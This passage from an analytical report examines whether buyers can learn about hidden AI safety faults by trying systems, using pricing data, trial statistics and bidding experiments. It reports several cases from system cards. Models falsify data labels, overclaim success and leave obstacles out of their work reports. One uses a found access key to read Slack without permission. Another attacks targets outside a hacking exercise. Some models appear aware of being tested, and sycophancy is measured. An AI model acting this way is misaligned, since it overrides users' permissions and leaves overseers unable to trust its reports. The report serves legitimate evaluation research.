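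The second explanation could account for the whole gap, even if using Claude never changed anyone's mind. In the survey, 79 percent of people had heard of Claude and 34 percent had used it in the past month. These figures imply that about 56 percent of those who had heard of it ranked it in their top three. The gap would then appear if 58 percent of the people who trusted Claude used it, compared with 23 percent of those who didn't. A difference of that size is quite plausible for a product that people trust with personal information.

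Greater trust doesn't clearly go with more payment either. People who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT put Claude higher 59 percent of the time. A slightly larger share of Claude's users were on a paid plan, 34 percent compared with 32 percent for ChatGPT, but employers and schools paid for more of Claude's users. The share who paid for themselves was slightly higher for ChatGPT, at 25 percent compared with 23 percent for Claude.

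In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents that could do everyday tasks for them, such as booking travel, managing money or helping with emotional distress. Each person rated how much they trusted an agent to do each of nine tasks and named the most they would pay for each. The median was $10 for a single payment and $5 for a monthly subscription, and about three in ten answers were zero.

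People who trusted the agent more were more often willing to pay something. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 45 percent higher odds of naming a one-time payment above zero, and 52 percent higher odds for a subscription. Starting from the average, the first increase would take the share willing to pay from about 71 percent to 78 percent. But among people who would pay something, trust had no clear connection with the amount.

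This could mean that trust mainly determines whether people buy a system at all, and that those who buy then pay according to how useful it is. Wheeler and colleagues did find that people named larger amounts when they expected the agent to save them money.

A discount could produce the same result. Suppose three people would pay 5, 10 and 30 for an agent they trusted, an average of 15. If distrust lowers the amount each would pay by 10, the first two will pay nothing and the third will pay 20. The average among those still willing to pay rises from 15 to 20, although everyone would pay less. We therefore can't tell whether there is a discount from the amounts named by people who are still willing to pay.

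The answers about privacy are just as hard to interpret. People who were more worried about privacy were no less likely to pay, and those of them who would make a single payment offered slightly more. They may have been thinking of tasks that involve sensitive information because those tasks matter a lot to them. But people trusted AI least with mental health and emotional support, and 44 percent would pay nothing for a single use of that kind, the highest share for any type of task.

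Trust in an agent to complete a task also covers more than safety. Someone may distrust an AI travel agent because it might leak their passport number or because it might book a bad hotel, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these worries.

### Prices in the market for language models

Sales records avoid the problems of imaginary purchases. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of language models and pay by the token, a short piece of text.

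The researchers estimated the price elasticity using open-source models, which many companies can run and sell. A simple comparison of prices and sales gave an elasticity of −0.55, which is probably too close to zero because better models tend to cost more. When the researchers compared companies selling the same model, the elasticity was −1.08, or −1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between the companies. At −1.11, a small price rise would barely change a company's revenue.

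The standard error of the last estimate is 0.22, so the true figure could easily be above or below −1. OpenRouter also chooses a seller, partly based on price, for customers who don't pick one, so some of this price sensitivity may come from its software rather than from buyers.

Even a precise estimate would reveal little about hidden safety. The researchers reasonably compared sellers of the same model to hold its quality constant, but a discount for the model's own hidden faults would then affect all the sellers alike. The estimate would therefore measure how readily buyers switch between companies that sell nearly the same thing. The elasticity for all language models together would be closer to zero, because a buyer who leaves one seller often goes to another.

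The price gap between open-source models and closed ones, which only their developers and chosen partners can sell, looks more like a discount. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score on tests of ability. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens sold on OpenRouter in December 2025.

Competition alone could explain the low price of open models, because more than 20 companies sell some of them and each has to keep its price close to its costs. But it doesn't explain why most buyers still choose the more expensive closed models. They must think closed models are better in some way that the test scores don't measure, or at least find switching troublesome.

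Safety is one of several possible explanations. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may mark down open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or less customer support. If buyers mainly feared what they couldn't inspect, one would expect them to mark down closed models more, since outsiders can examine open models more thoroughly. But buyers may still prefer a well-known developer that has a reputation to lose.

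Buyers with a lot at stake don't always pay more either. On OpenRouter, people doing legal work paid an average of $0.16 per million tokens of input, about the same as people translating text, while people trying to improve a website's position in search results paid $1.40. This doesn't show that lawyers won't pay extra for reliability, because they may be willing to pay more than they did, and those who use OpenRouter may not be typical.

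### Customers after an incident

If buyers discount for hidden safety, bad news about a system should make them willing to pay less for it or lead them to choose another. The safety incidents of 2026 could test this, but none of the studies cited here followed customers afterward. Demirer and colleagues' data end in December 2025. Zou surveyed users in June 2026, and Wheeler and colleagues finished in July, before OpenAI disclosed the six incidents described earlier.

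Sales figures from after an incident would need careful interpretation, because customers switch models for many other reasons. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had all appeared since February of that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. If an incident had occurred in the same week, that drop would have looked like a reaction to it.

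Customers may also stay with a system they have come to distrust. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, noted that customers keep using the same models even though switching seems easy, perhaps because of a model's brand or how well it works with their other tools. Demirer and colleagues found in data from Microsoft's cloud service that about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one. A firm that relies on one model might respond to an incident by restricting what the system may do, which wouldn't show up as a lost customer.

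Market shares would also not reveal a loss of confidence in the whole industry. Suppose three companies each have a third of the market, and an incident at one of them reduces what customers will pay for any AI system by the same amount. If all three cut their prices by that amount, each will still have a third. The discount would show up only in prices, and prices for models of a given ability have been falling steeply anyway.

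## What can a buyer learn about safety by trying a system?

A buyer who tries an AI system can learn a lot about its common faults but very little about its rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 20 tasks will almost certainly show up in a trial of 200 tasks. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has only a 2 percent chance of showing up in the same trial. Yet a firm that later gives the system 1,000 tasks a day will run into that fault about every ten days.

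### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random in a share p of its tasks. The probability that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that probability is 98 percent for 200 tasks and 5 percent for 30,000.

A buyer doesn't know the failure rate p, but can work out which rates would make a clean record unlikely. If the rate were above about 3/n, a buyer would see n tasks without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, and the shortcut is known as the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 200 clean tasks, the bound is still about one in 67. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks.

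Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect hasn't appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, says that regulators require it and warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that nobody in the trial had. A buyer who accepts less certainty needs fewer tasks. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula for other confidence levels. At 80 percent confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.6/n, so 16,000 tasks without a failure would be enough to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

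Researchers who test language models run into the same limit. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 670. Running each model 2,000 times was therefore not enough to show whether extra training had made failures rarer. A much larger sample did show an improvement, but it was very expensive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) deals with models that are right 99.999 percent of the time. Checking this directly would take about 300,000 tasks without an error.

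### What clean tasks do to the price

A buyer can't work out how likely a system is to be safe from the rule of three alone, because that also depends on how common unsafe systems are. The buyer in the earlier example would pay 100 for a safe system, 40 for an unsafe one and 70 when half of all systems are safe. Suppose that unsafe systems fail once in 10,000 tasks and safe ones once in a million, and that the buyer notices every failure.

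Let S be the chance that a safe system gets through the trial without a failure, and U the chance that an unsafe one does. Since the buyer started out thinking that both kinds were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the system is safe = S / (S + U)

For 200 tasks, S is 99.98 percent and U is 98.02 percent. The chance that the system is safe rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, and the buyer's willingness to pay rises from 70 to 70.3, which removes one hundredth of the discount.

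| Clean tasks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the system is safe | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 70 |
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 50.5% | 70.3 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 57% | 74 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 73% | 84 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97 |

If unsafe systems instead failed once in 20 tasks, one would complete 200 tasks without a failure only about once in 28,500 trials. A buyer who saw no failures in 200 tasks would therefore pay almost exactly 100.

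Seeing a failure is far more informative than not seeing one. In the original example, a failure is a hundred times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one, so a buyer who saw one would put the chance that the system is safe at about 1 percent and pay 40.6. But out of every 100 buyers who ran 200 tasks, only about one would see a failure, and the other 99 would learn almost nothing.

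### Why real trials teach less than this

The calculation assumes that the trial tasks are a fair sample of later use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, given a particular mix of tasks. The same model can therefore be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another who uses it for a different mix of tasks.

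Suppose 99 percent of an office's tasks are routine letters, which the system never gets wrong, and 1 percent are payments, which it gets wrong once in a hundred times. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. A buyer who tries it only on letters will never see a failure. A buyer who suspects that payments are the weak point can test those alone, and 300 clean payments would rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. A trial on the office's usual mix of tasks would need about 30,000 tasks to include that many payments.

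The wording of a request can matter as much as the kind of task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when its instructions explained the harm false labels would do. People trying out a system may write more careful instructions than their colleagues will a year later.

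Language models' output is also partly random, so the same request can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) therefore measures safety by sending a model the same prompt many times and counting the failures. If a system complies with a dangerous request one time in 50, a buyer who tries the request once will probably see it refuse.

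The buyer also has to notice failures. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives advice on judging medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they followed for how long. Someone trying an AI system often looks only at whether the job got done. In an example from OpenAI, an employee had asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why duplicate notifications were appearing. In a simulated rerun of the task, the model found a service's secret access key and, without asking permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program. A user who cared only about the notifications might have been satisfied.

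A buyer cannot always rely on a system's own reports instead of checking its work. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these two OpenAI models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they described their work. If a buyer notices only one failure in ten, 30,000 tasks with no noticed failures provide no more evidence than 3,000 that the buyer has checked perfectly. In the example, the buyer would then pay up to 74 instead of 97.

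A trial also takes time, and the system may change before the trial has produced enough evidence. OpenAI added safety information about two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card on 22 September 2026. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update to both. A customer who wanted 30,000 clean tasks in the 15 days between those dates would have needed 2,000 a day, and would then have had to decide how far the results applied to the updated models.

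Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### People who try to make a system fail

Expert testers can find failures in fewer trials by creating situations in which failures are common. The GPT-6 Astra system card lets us compare such tests with ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated environment. An automated monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600.

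The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a harder test. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

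At these rates, a single run of the institute's first test had a 12 percent chance of exposing serious misbehaviour, the same as 200 ordinary coding tasks together. But the two figures cover different kinds of misbehaviour, and neither measures how often GPT-6 Astra would attack an outside target in an ordinary office, where few people give it impossible hacking exercises.

Different testers can also get very different results for the same fault. OpenAI built its own test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when a task was difficult or impossible. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. The strength of a 0 percent result depends on the number of cases. After 100 cases without a failure, the true rate in that test could still be 3 percent. The result is also little evidence of how the model would behave in other tests, as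 the institute's 60 runs show. OpenAI warned in the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared ordinary and hostile users more directly. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes three kinds of testing on seven AI applications from five organisations: a fixed list of prompts, attempts to break the application's rules, and realistic use. For example, a TV guide was supposed to discuss a series without giving away the plot. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. The table shows their rule-breaking scores on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

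| Application | Fixed prompts | Testers trying to break the rules | Realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| TV guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications looked worse when people were trying to break them than in realistic use, though the difference was small for the travel planner. The meal planner looked worst on the fixed list of only eight prompts. Most of these prompts added a requirement, such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a budget of $50, so a short list of well-chosen questions can reveal more than a long chat. Three examples from a pilot can't show how large such differences usually are.

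The pilot also shows how hard it can be to recognise a failure. NIST had annotators read the conversations, and in 111 of 741 judgements they couldn't tell whether the application had broken its rules. In realistic use, users gave the TV guide the best possible score for not revealing spoilers, while the annotators gave it 3.26 for rule-breaking. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. But the annotators also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so they may have been objecting to that rather than to spoilers.

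### Pilots on a buyer's own data

Hostile testing shows what can go wrong, but to estimate how often it will, a buyer needs tasks that resemble their own. Research at OpenAI suggests that the difference between the two kinds of test is large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write another. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and later compared the results with the model's behaviour after release.

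When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84 percent of cases. For the types that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time, while predictions based on those prompts were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

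Accuracy also depended on the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues' estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations, and 2.44 when they used a public collection from 2023 and 2024. This supports the case for pilots on a buyer's own data, since a law firm's past contracts should be a better guide to its future contracts than a public benchmark is.

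A firm could copy the method by giving a new system last year's tasks and checking the results. If the system is an agent that can delete files or send emails, the firm would first need a safe copy of its own computer systems, because otherwise the trial could cause the harm it was meant to detect. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools the agent would use. Without further help, an AI judge picked the imitations as the real tools 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model had aids such as a copy of the original code and a database of past tool responses, the figure was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

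Even a good simulation can be badly wrong about a particular fault. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues had predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but it happened in 35.2. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its models' instructions during this time. A buyer's pilot in one month may therefore not be a good guide to how the system will behave in the next.

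Large firms can collect enough tasks. A person who gives a system 20 tasks every working day would need about six years to reach 30,000, while a firm with 100 such people would need 15 working days. Checking the results is harder and would take 500 hours at one minute each. Developers can draw on the conversations of all their customers. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up about 100 times in a million, so a developer that looks for it can find it long before most customers have seen it once. But Williams and colleagues point out that even a million conversations would probably not include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

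A shorter pilot can still be useful if minor faults correlate with serious ones. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overclaiming success, in 13.6 percent of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also raised fewer serious flags for Astra (34) than for Sol (73).

Suppose a buyer has one of these two models and considers both equally likely. After 200 tasks without a serious flag, the chance that it is Astra is only 54 percent. But if 27 of those tasks had minor flags, about as many as expected from Astra, the minor flags alone would raise the chance to 92 percent. This assumes the buyer is as good at spotting minor faults as OpenAI's monitor, and the link between minor and serious faults might not hold for other models. It didn't hold for every fault here either, because Astra received more flags than Sol for searching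 for passwords and access keys.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A trial usually records only whether each answer was good or bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learned more by estimating how likely each request was to produce a bad answer, even when the model had answered it safely. Most of the danger tends to come from a few requests with an unusually high probability of a bad answer. The more requests a model receives, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be.

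Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found that this worst case grows in a regular pattern. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 requests does so once in 1,000 attempts. The natural logarithm of the number of attempts has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold, it will be 5.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.9 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

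The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method relies on the ten most dangerous requests in the sample, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes later requests will be of the same kind as those in the sample.

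A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate could still tell apart the safe and unsafe systems in the example above, whose failure rates differ by a factor of 100. Few buyers could make such a forecast, because it requires either the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words, which not every seller reveals, or sending every request many times. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* also needs these probabilities. It undoes part of a model's extra training to make failures common enough to count, then uses that count to estimate the finished model's failure rate.

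### Which safety properties a trial can reveal

A trial of a few hundred tasks can give a buyer good evidence about:

- mistakes that occur more than about once in a hundred tasks, if the buyer can recognise them
- how the system usually responds to a particular risky request, if the buyer repeats the request many times
- whether it respects limits that come up often, such as asking before it deletes a file, if the buyer keeps a log of what it does
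- whether its reports on its own work are accurate, if the buyer checks the work

The same trial can reveal little or nothing about:

- serious harm that occurs once in thousands of tasks or less
- behaviour in situations that the trial didn't include, such as an attack by an outsider
- harm that leaves no sign the buyer would notice, such as a copied file or bad advice on an unfamiliar subject
- what the developer does with the buyer's data
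- harm to people other than the buyer
- how the system will behave after its next update

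## What does trying a system do to what people believe and pay?

A short trial gives little evidence about rare harm, so it should barely change what a buyer will pay for safety. In the earlier example, 200 tasks without a failure justify raising the price from 70 to 70.3. After such a trial, real people may be far more or far less confident than this small increase warrants.

None of the studies cited here measures how a trial changes the discount for hidden safety. The closest evidence comes from free trials of ordinary software, experiments on how people judge AI from a few answers, and a large experiment in which people talked to four language models and then bid for them.

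### Free trials of ordinary software

Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, analysed an experiment by a company that sells a software suite by subscription. The company used to give every new user 30 days of free, unlimited use. In the experiment, it randomly assigned 337,724 new users to free trials of 7, 14 or 30 days, then followed their subscriptions for two years.

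Giving everybody the shortest trial, 7 days, instead of 30 days would raise subscriptions by 5.59 percent. A 14-day trial made no significant difference.

A 30-day trial shows people at least as much about how good the software is as a 7-day trial does, but it also gives them more time to find out that they don't need it, or to finish a job for free and leave. Yoganarasimhan and colleagues looked for signs of this behavior by predicting the best trial length for each user. Users whose predicted best length was 7 days, whom the researchers call free-riders, were more often beginners and students, and they subscribed least. Those whose predicted best length was 14 days, whom the researchers call learners, used the software more and subscribed more. The researchers based these labels on their interpretation of how people behaved, not on reasons people gave.

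Every user in the experiment got a trial, so the experiment can't show what trials do compared with no trial. It also can't show how much anyone's willingness to pay changed, because a sale shows only that the buyer was willing to pay at least the asking price.

Other studies compare users who behaved differently during a trial, or who joined in different ways. The American Marketing Association's *Selecting and Optimizing the Freemium Sales Model* summarises a 2022 study by Li, in which people who used the software often during a free trial were more likely to subscribe, but people who explored more of the company's products were less likely to. Frequent use may have persuaded people to subscribe, or people who needed the software may have used it more.

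Datta, Foubert and Van Heerde studied a European digital television provider in *The Challenge of Retaining Customers Acquired with Free Trials* (2015). The NZ Herald reported that, in a sample of 16,512, customers who joined through a free trial stayed only a third as long as regular customers. This doesn't show that trying the service put people off, because a free offer attracts some people who would never have paid, and a trial that helps people discover they don't want a service will also shorten the average stay.

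In an ordinary trial, people mostly learn how a product works and whether it suits them. The same is true of a free tier of an AI system. If more people pay for a chatbot after trying it, the most likely reason is that they found it useful, so the increase doesn't show whether they think it is safe.

### The seller chooses what the buyer sees

A seller decides how long a trial lasts, when to offer it and which features to include. These choices affect which faults buyers discover. Suppose a system has a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, and a user gives it 20 tasks a day. A 30-day trial has a 45 percent chance of exposing the fault, compared with 13 percent for a 7-day trial. A seller who picks 7 days to gain more subscribers will also show the fault to fewer of them, even without meaning to hide it.

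Foubert concluded from simulations in another study of free trials that companies should wait to offer trials until a service has proved itself in the field, because a bad early trial can lose customers for good. This advice is reasonable, and following it means that customers try something close to what they will get. But it also gives sellers a reason to let people try a system only once they expect the trial to go well.

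Demonstrations give the seller even more control, because the seller can pick the tasks. Suppose an unsafe system fails at one task in 20 and a safe one never fails. An unsafe system would pass 20 typical tasks only 36 percent of the time, so if a buyer chooses the tasks and sees no failure, the chance that the system is safe rises from 50 to 74 percent. The buyer in the earlier example should then pay 84 instead of 70. If the seller chose 20 tasks that it had already checked the system could do, both kinds of system would pass, so the buyer should still pay 70.

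A buyer who forgets who chose the tasks will pay 84 for both kinds.

### What people conclude from a few answers

Even when buyers choose the tasks they try a system on, they have to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses in a survey. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

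For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. Seeing it answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, didn't change what they expected of its arithmetic. When the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's reactions, it predicted a revised estimate after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones.

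People also generalised in ways that misled them. After seeing one model correctly work out a figure in an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models from 2024 or earlier on how well people's predicted beliefs matched what each model could do, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt counted equally. When misplaced confidence counted 99 times as much, as it might in medicine, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

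The researchers conclude that more capable models can make people overconfident, but the gap is small and comes from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions. The level of the scores seems more important than the gap. At that weighting, a score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. For each of the eight models, people would have given its wrong answers roughly a 60 percent chance of being right.

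Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to a 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82 percent right, and did about as well on problems that people found hard as on easy ones. But the 911 people who predicted its results expected it to do worse on the hard ones. They also lost more confidence in it when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

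*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern when people predicted how GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average guesses were closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this. Someone who finds that an assistant writes well might therefore assume it is also careful with passwords, though neither study tested safety.

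More experience doesn't always correct these beliefs. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had solved the problem. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both easy and hard problems. Humans were right 78 percent of the time on easy problems and 23 percent on hard ones. The best strategy was to choose the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

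Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The other half saw the same AI as an anonymous "black box". At the end, 34 percent of the chatbot group gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of the black-box group. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the AI's presentation must have affected what people learned from the same record of successes and failures.

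The 34 percent made an understandable mistake, because someone who tried humans and the AI 15 times each on easy problems would be trying to detect a difference of 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 16. The mistake also did little harm, since it lost them about one correct answer in the last 20 problems. Serious faults in a real product do much more harm, but most are even harder to spot.

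A bad first impression can mislead people as well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot. Half saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might. The others saw equally useless answers that no person would have given, such as advice on baby food in reply to a question about car seats. Trust fell 75 percent further in the second group, and 39 percent of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the first group. Few people went on to use Dewey, about 15 in the first group and 6 in the second.

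Dewey was usually right, so these strange answers were a poor guide to its quality. But people who judge a system by how human its mistakes look may overestimate its safety. A wrong drug dose in a sensible-sounding paragraph looks like a mistake a tired doctor might make, yet it is much more dangerous than a confused answer about baby food.

### Learning needs somebody to reveal the answer

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, asked whether people can judge an algorithm by using it. In each of 16 rounds, participants had a minute to guess the number of dots in a picture, which held about 900 to 3,100. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted dots near the edges of the picture, where there were fewer, so its estimates were too low.

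Some participants saw only the estimates. Others also got an explanation of how the algorithm worked, the right answer after each round, or both. The explanation and the right answers each made people follow the algorithm less, but only the right answers improved their guesses. People who got both did no better than people who got neither.

The researchers have changed their interpretation of this. In 2022 they concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality, and that algorithms therefore have traits of a credence good. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) still report that most people who had no extra help could not assess the algorithm, but they give this finding little weight because it depends so much on the task.

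The caution in the later version seems justified. The algorithm's quality was hidden only until participants were told the number of dots, after which they could treat it as an experience quality. But the improvement may not mean that they had learned to judge the algorithm, because the last right answer also gave them a starting point for guessing the number in the next picture.

Biermann and colleagues also ran a version in which the dots were evenly spread in every second round, so the algorithm's estimates were accurate in those rounds. These participants got both the explanation and the right answers. They followed the algorithm more closely when it was accurate, and its good performance in those rounds didn't lead them to trust it more in the others. With enough information, people can distinguish between what a system does well and what it does badly.

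Someone trying an AI system gets this kind of feedback about some of its features, such as whether the code it writes runs. But nobody tells the user if the system has copied a file to a public website.

Without such feedback, people can pay too much as well as too little, so buyers who are unsure about quality don't necessarily apply a discount. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let people buy forecasts of share prices from an algorithm, financial experts or other participants, under rules that rewarded honest bids. People paid the most for the algorithm's advice, although it was no better than the rest and gained them less than it cost.

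### Bidding for four language models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a trial of competing AI systems. In September 2025 the researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries, out of a group of 1,500 who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier.

Each person tried four models without knowing which was which. One was the base model, a small version of Meta's language model Llama. The researchers had trained a second on the whole group's ratings to give more of the kinds of answers people liked, and had adapted a third to each person's own ratings. The fourth was an untuned Llama model given a written description of the user.

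Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw the four models' replies side by side, and then talked to all four for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10.

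The researchers told participants that they would pick one model at random and compare the participant's bid for it with a cost price that the participant couldn't influence. Anyone who bid at least that price would get the subscription and pay the cost price, not the bid. Under this rule, it is best to bid exactly what the subscription is worth to you. Someone who values it at $5 but bids $3 will miss out if the price is $4, and if they bid $7, they may have to pay $6.

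The average bid was $2.96, and 18 percent of bids were zero. The table compares each model with the base.

| Model | Difference in rating (0 to 100) | Difference in weekly bid |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, and adapted to the user's own ratings | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on the whole group's ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Untuned, with a description of the user | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The 43 cents has a margin of error of 9 cents and is about 15 percent of what people bid for the base model. The extra 10 cents for adapting the model to the individual could be due to chance.

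Visible faults affected bids much more. Sometimes a model failed to reply, usually because the researchers had run out of computing capacity. When this happened at the first message, people bid $2.57 less for that model, which brought the bid close to zero. A failure later in the conversation lowered bids by 44 cents. People who try a system therefore do bid less when they see a fault, even when the fault is weak evidence about the model itself.

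The tuned models also differed from the untuned ones in ways that people may not have recognised as faults. Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score every conversation for sycophancy (flattery, excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement) on a ten-point scale, and the tuned models scored 0.50 higher. They also wrote longer replies, gave more specific answers and behaved more like a friend.

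People gave higher ratings to conversations that scored higher on sycophancy. Among conversations of the same length with the same scores for other traits, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 4.88 points higher for each extra point for specific answers, and 1.11 points higher for each extra point for friend-like behaviour.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much sycophancy could have added to the bids. The two tuned models were rated about 6.9 points higher on average than the two untuned ones. Half a point of sycophancy would account for about 1.1 of those points, or a sixth. If bids rose in proportion to ratings, sycophancy would have added about 8 cents a week, and more specific answers about twice as much. Most of the premium would then have come from things users might reasonably want.

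Sycophancy may not have caused even the 8 cents. The researchers didn't vary it independently, and users may have influenced the models rather than the reverse. Users rarely flattered the models, but when a user's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's next reply scored 0.15 points higher. The model's effect on the user was only 0.06 points. A conversation that was going well for some other reason could have become both sycophantic and highly rated.

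Nobody paid either, and participants learned only at the end that the researchers couldn't supply any subscriptions. If participants believed the instructions, their bids should be a better measure of what they would pay than answers to an ordinary survey question, but many may have doubted that a university would sell them a chatbot. Those who correctly answered test questions about the payment rule bid less, although this didn't change the differences between models.

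Two missing measurements matter more for the discount. Kirk and colleagues collected no bids before the conversations, so the experiment can't show whether trying the models raised or lowered what people would pay. They also didn't measure how often each model did harm, so the bids can't show whether the tuned models were more or less dangerous than the base model.

### A fault that users liked

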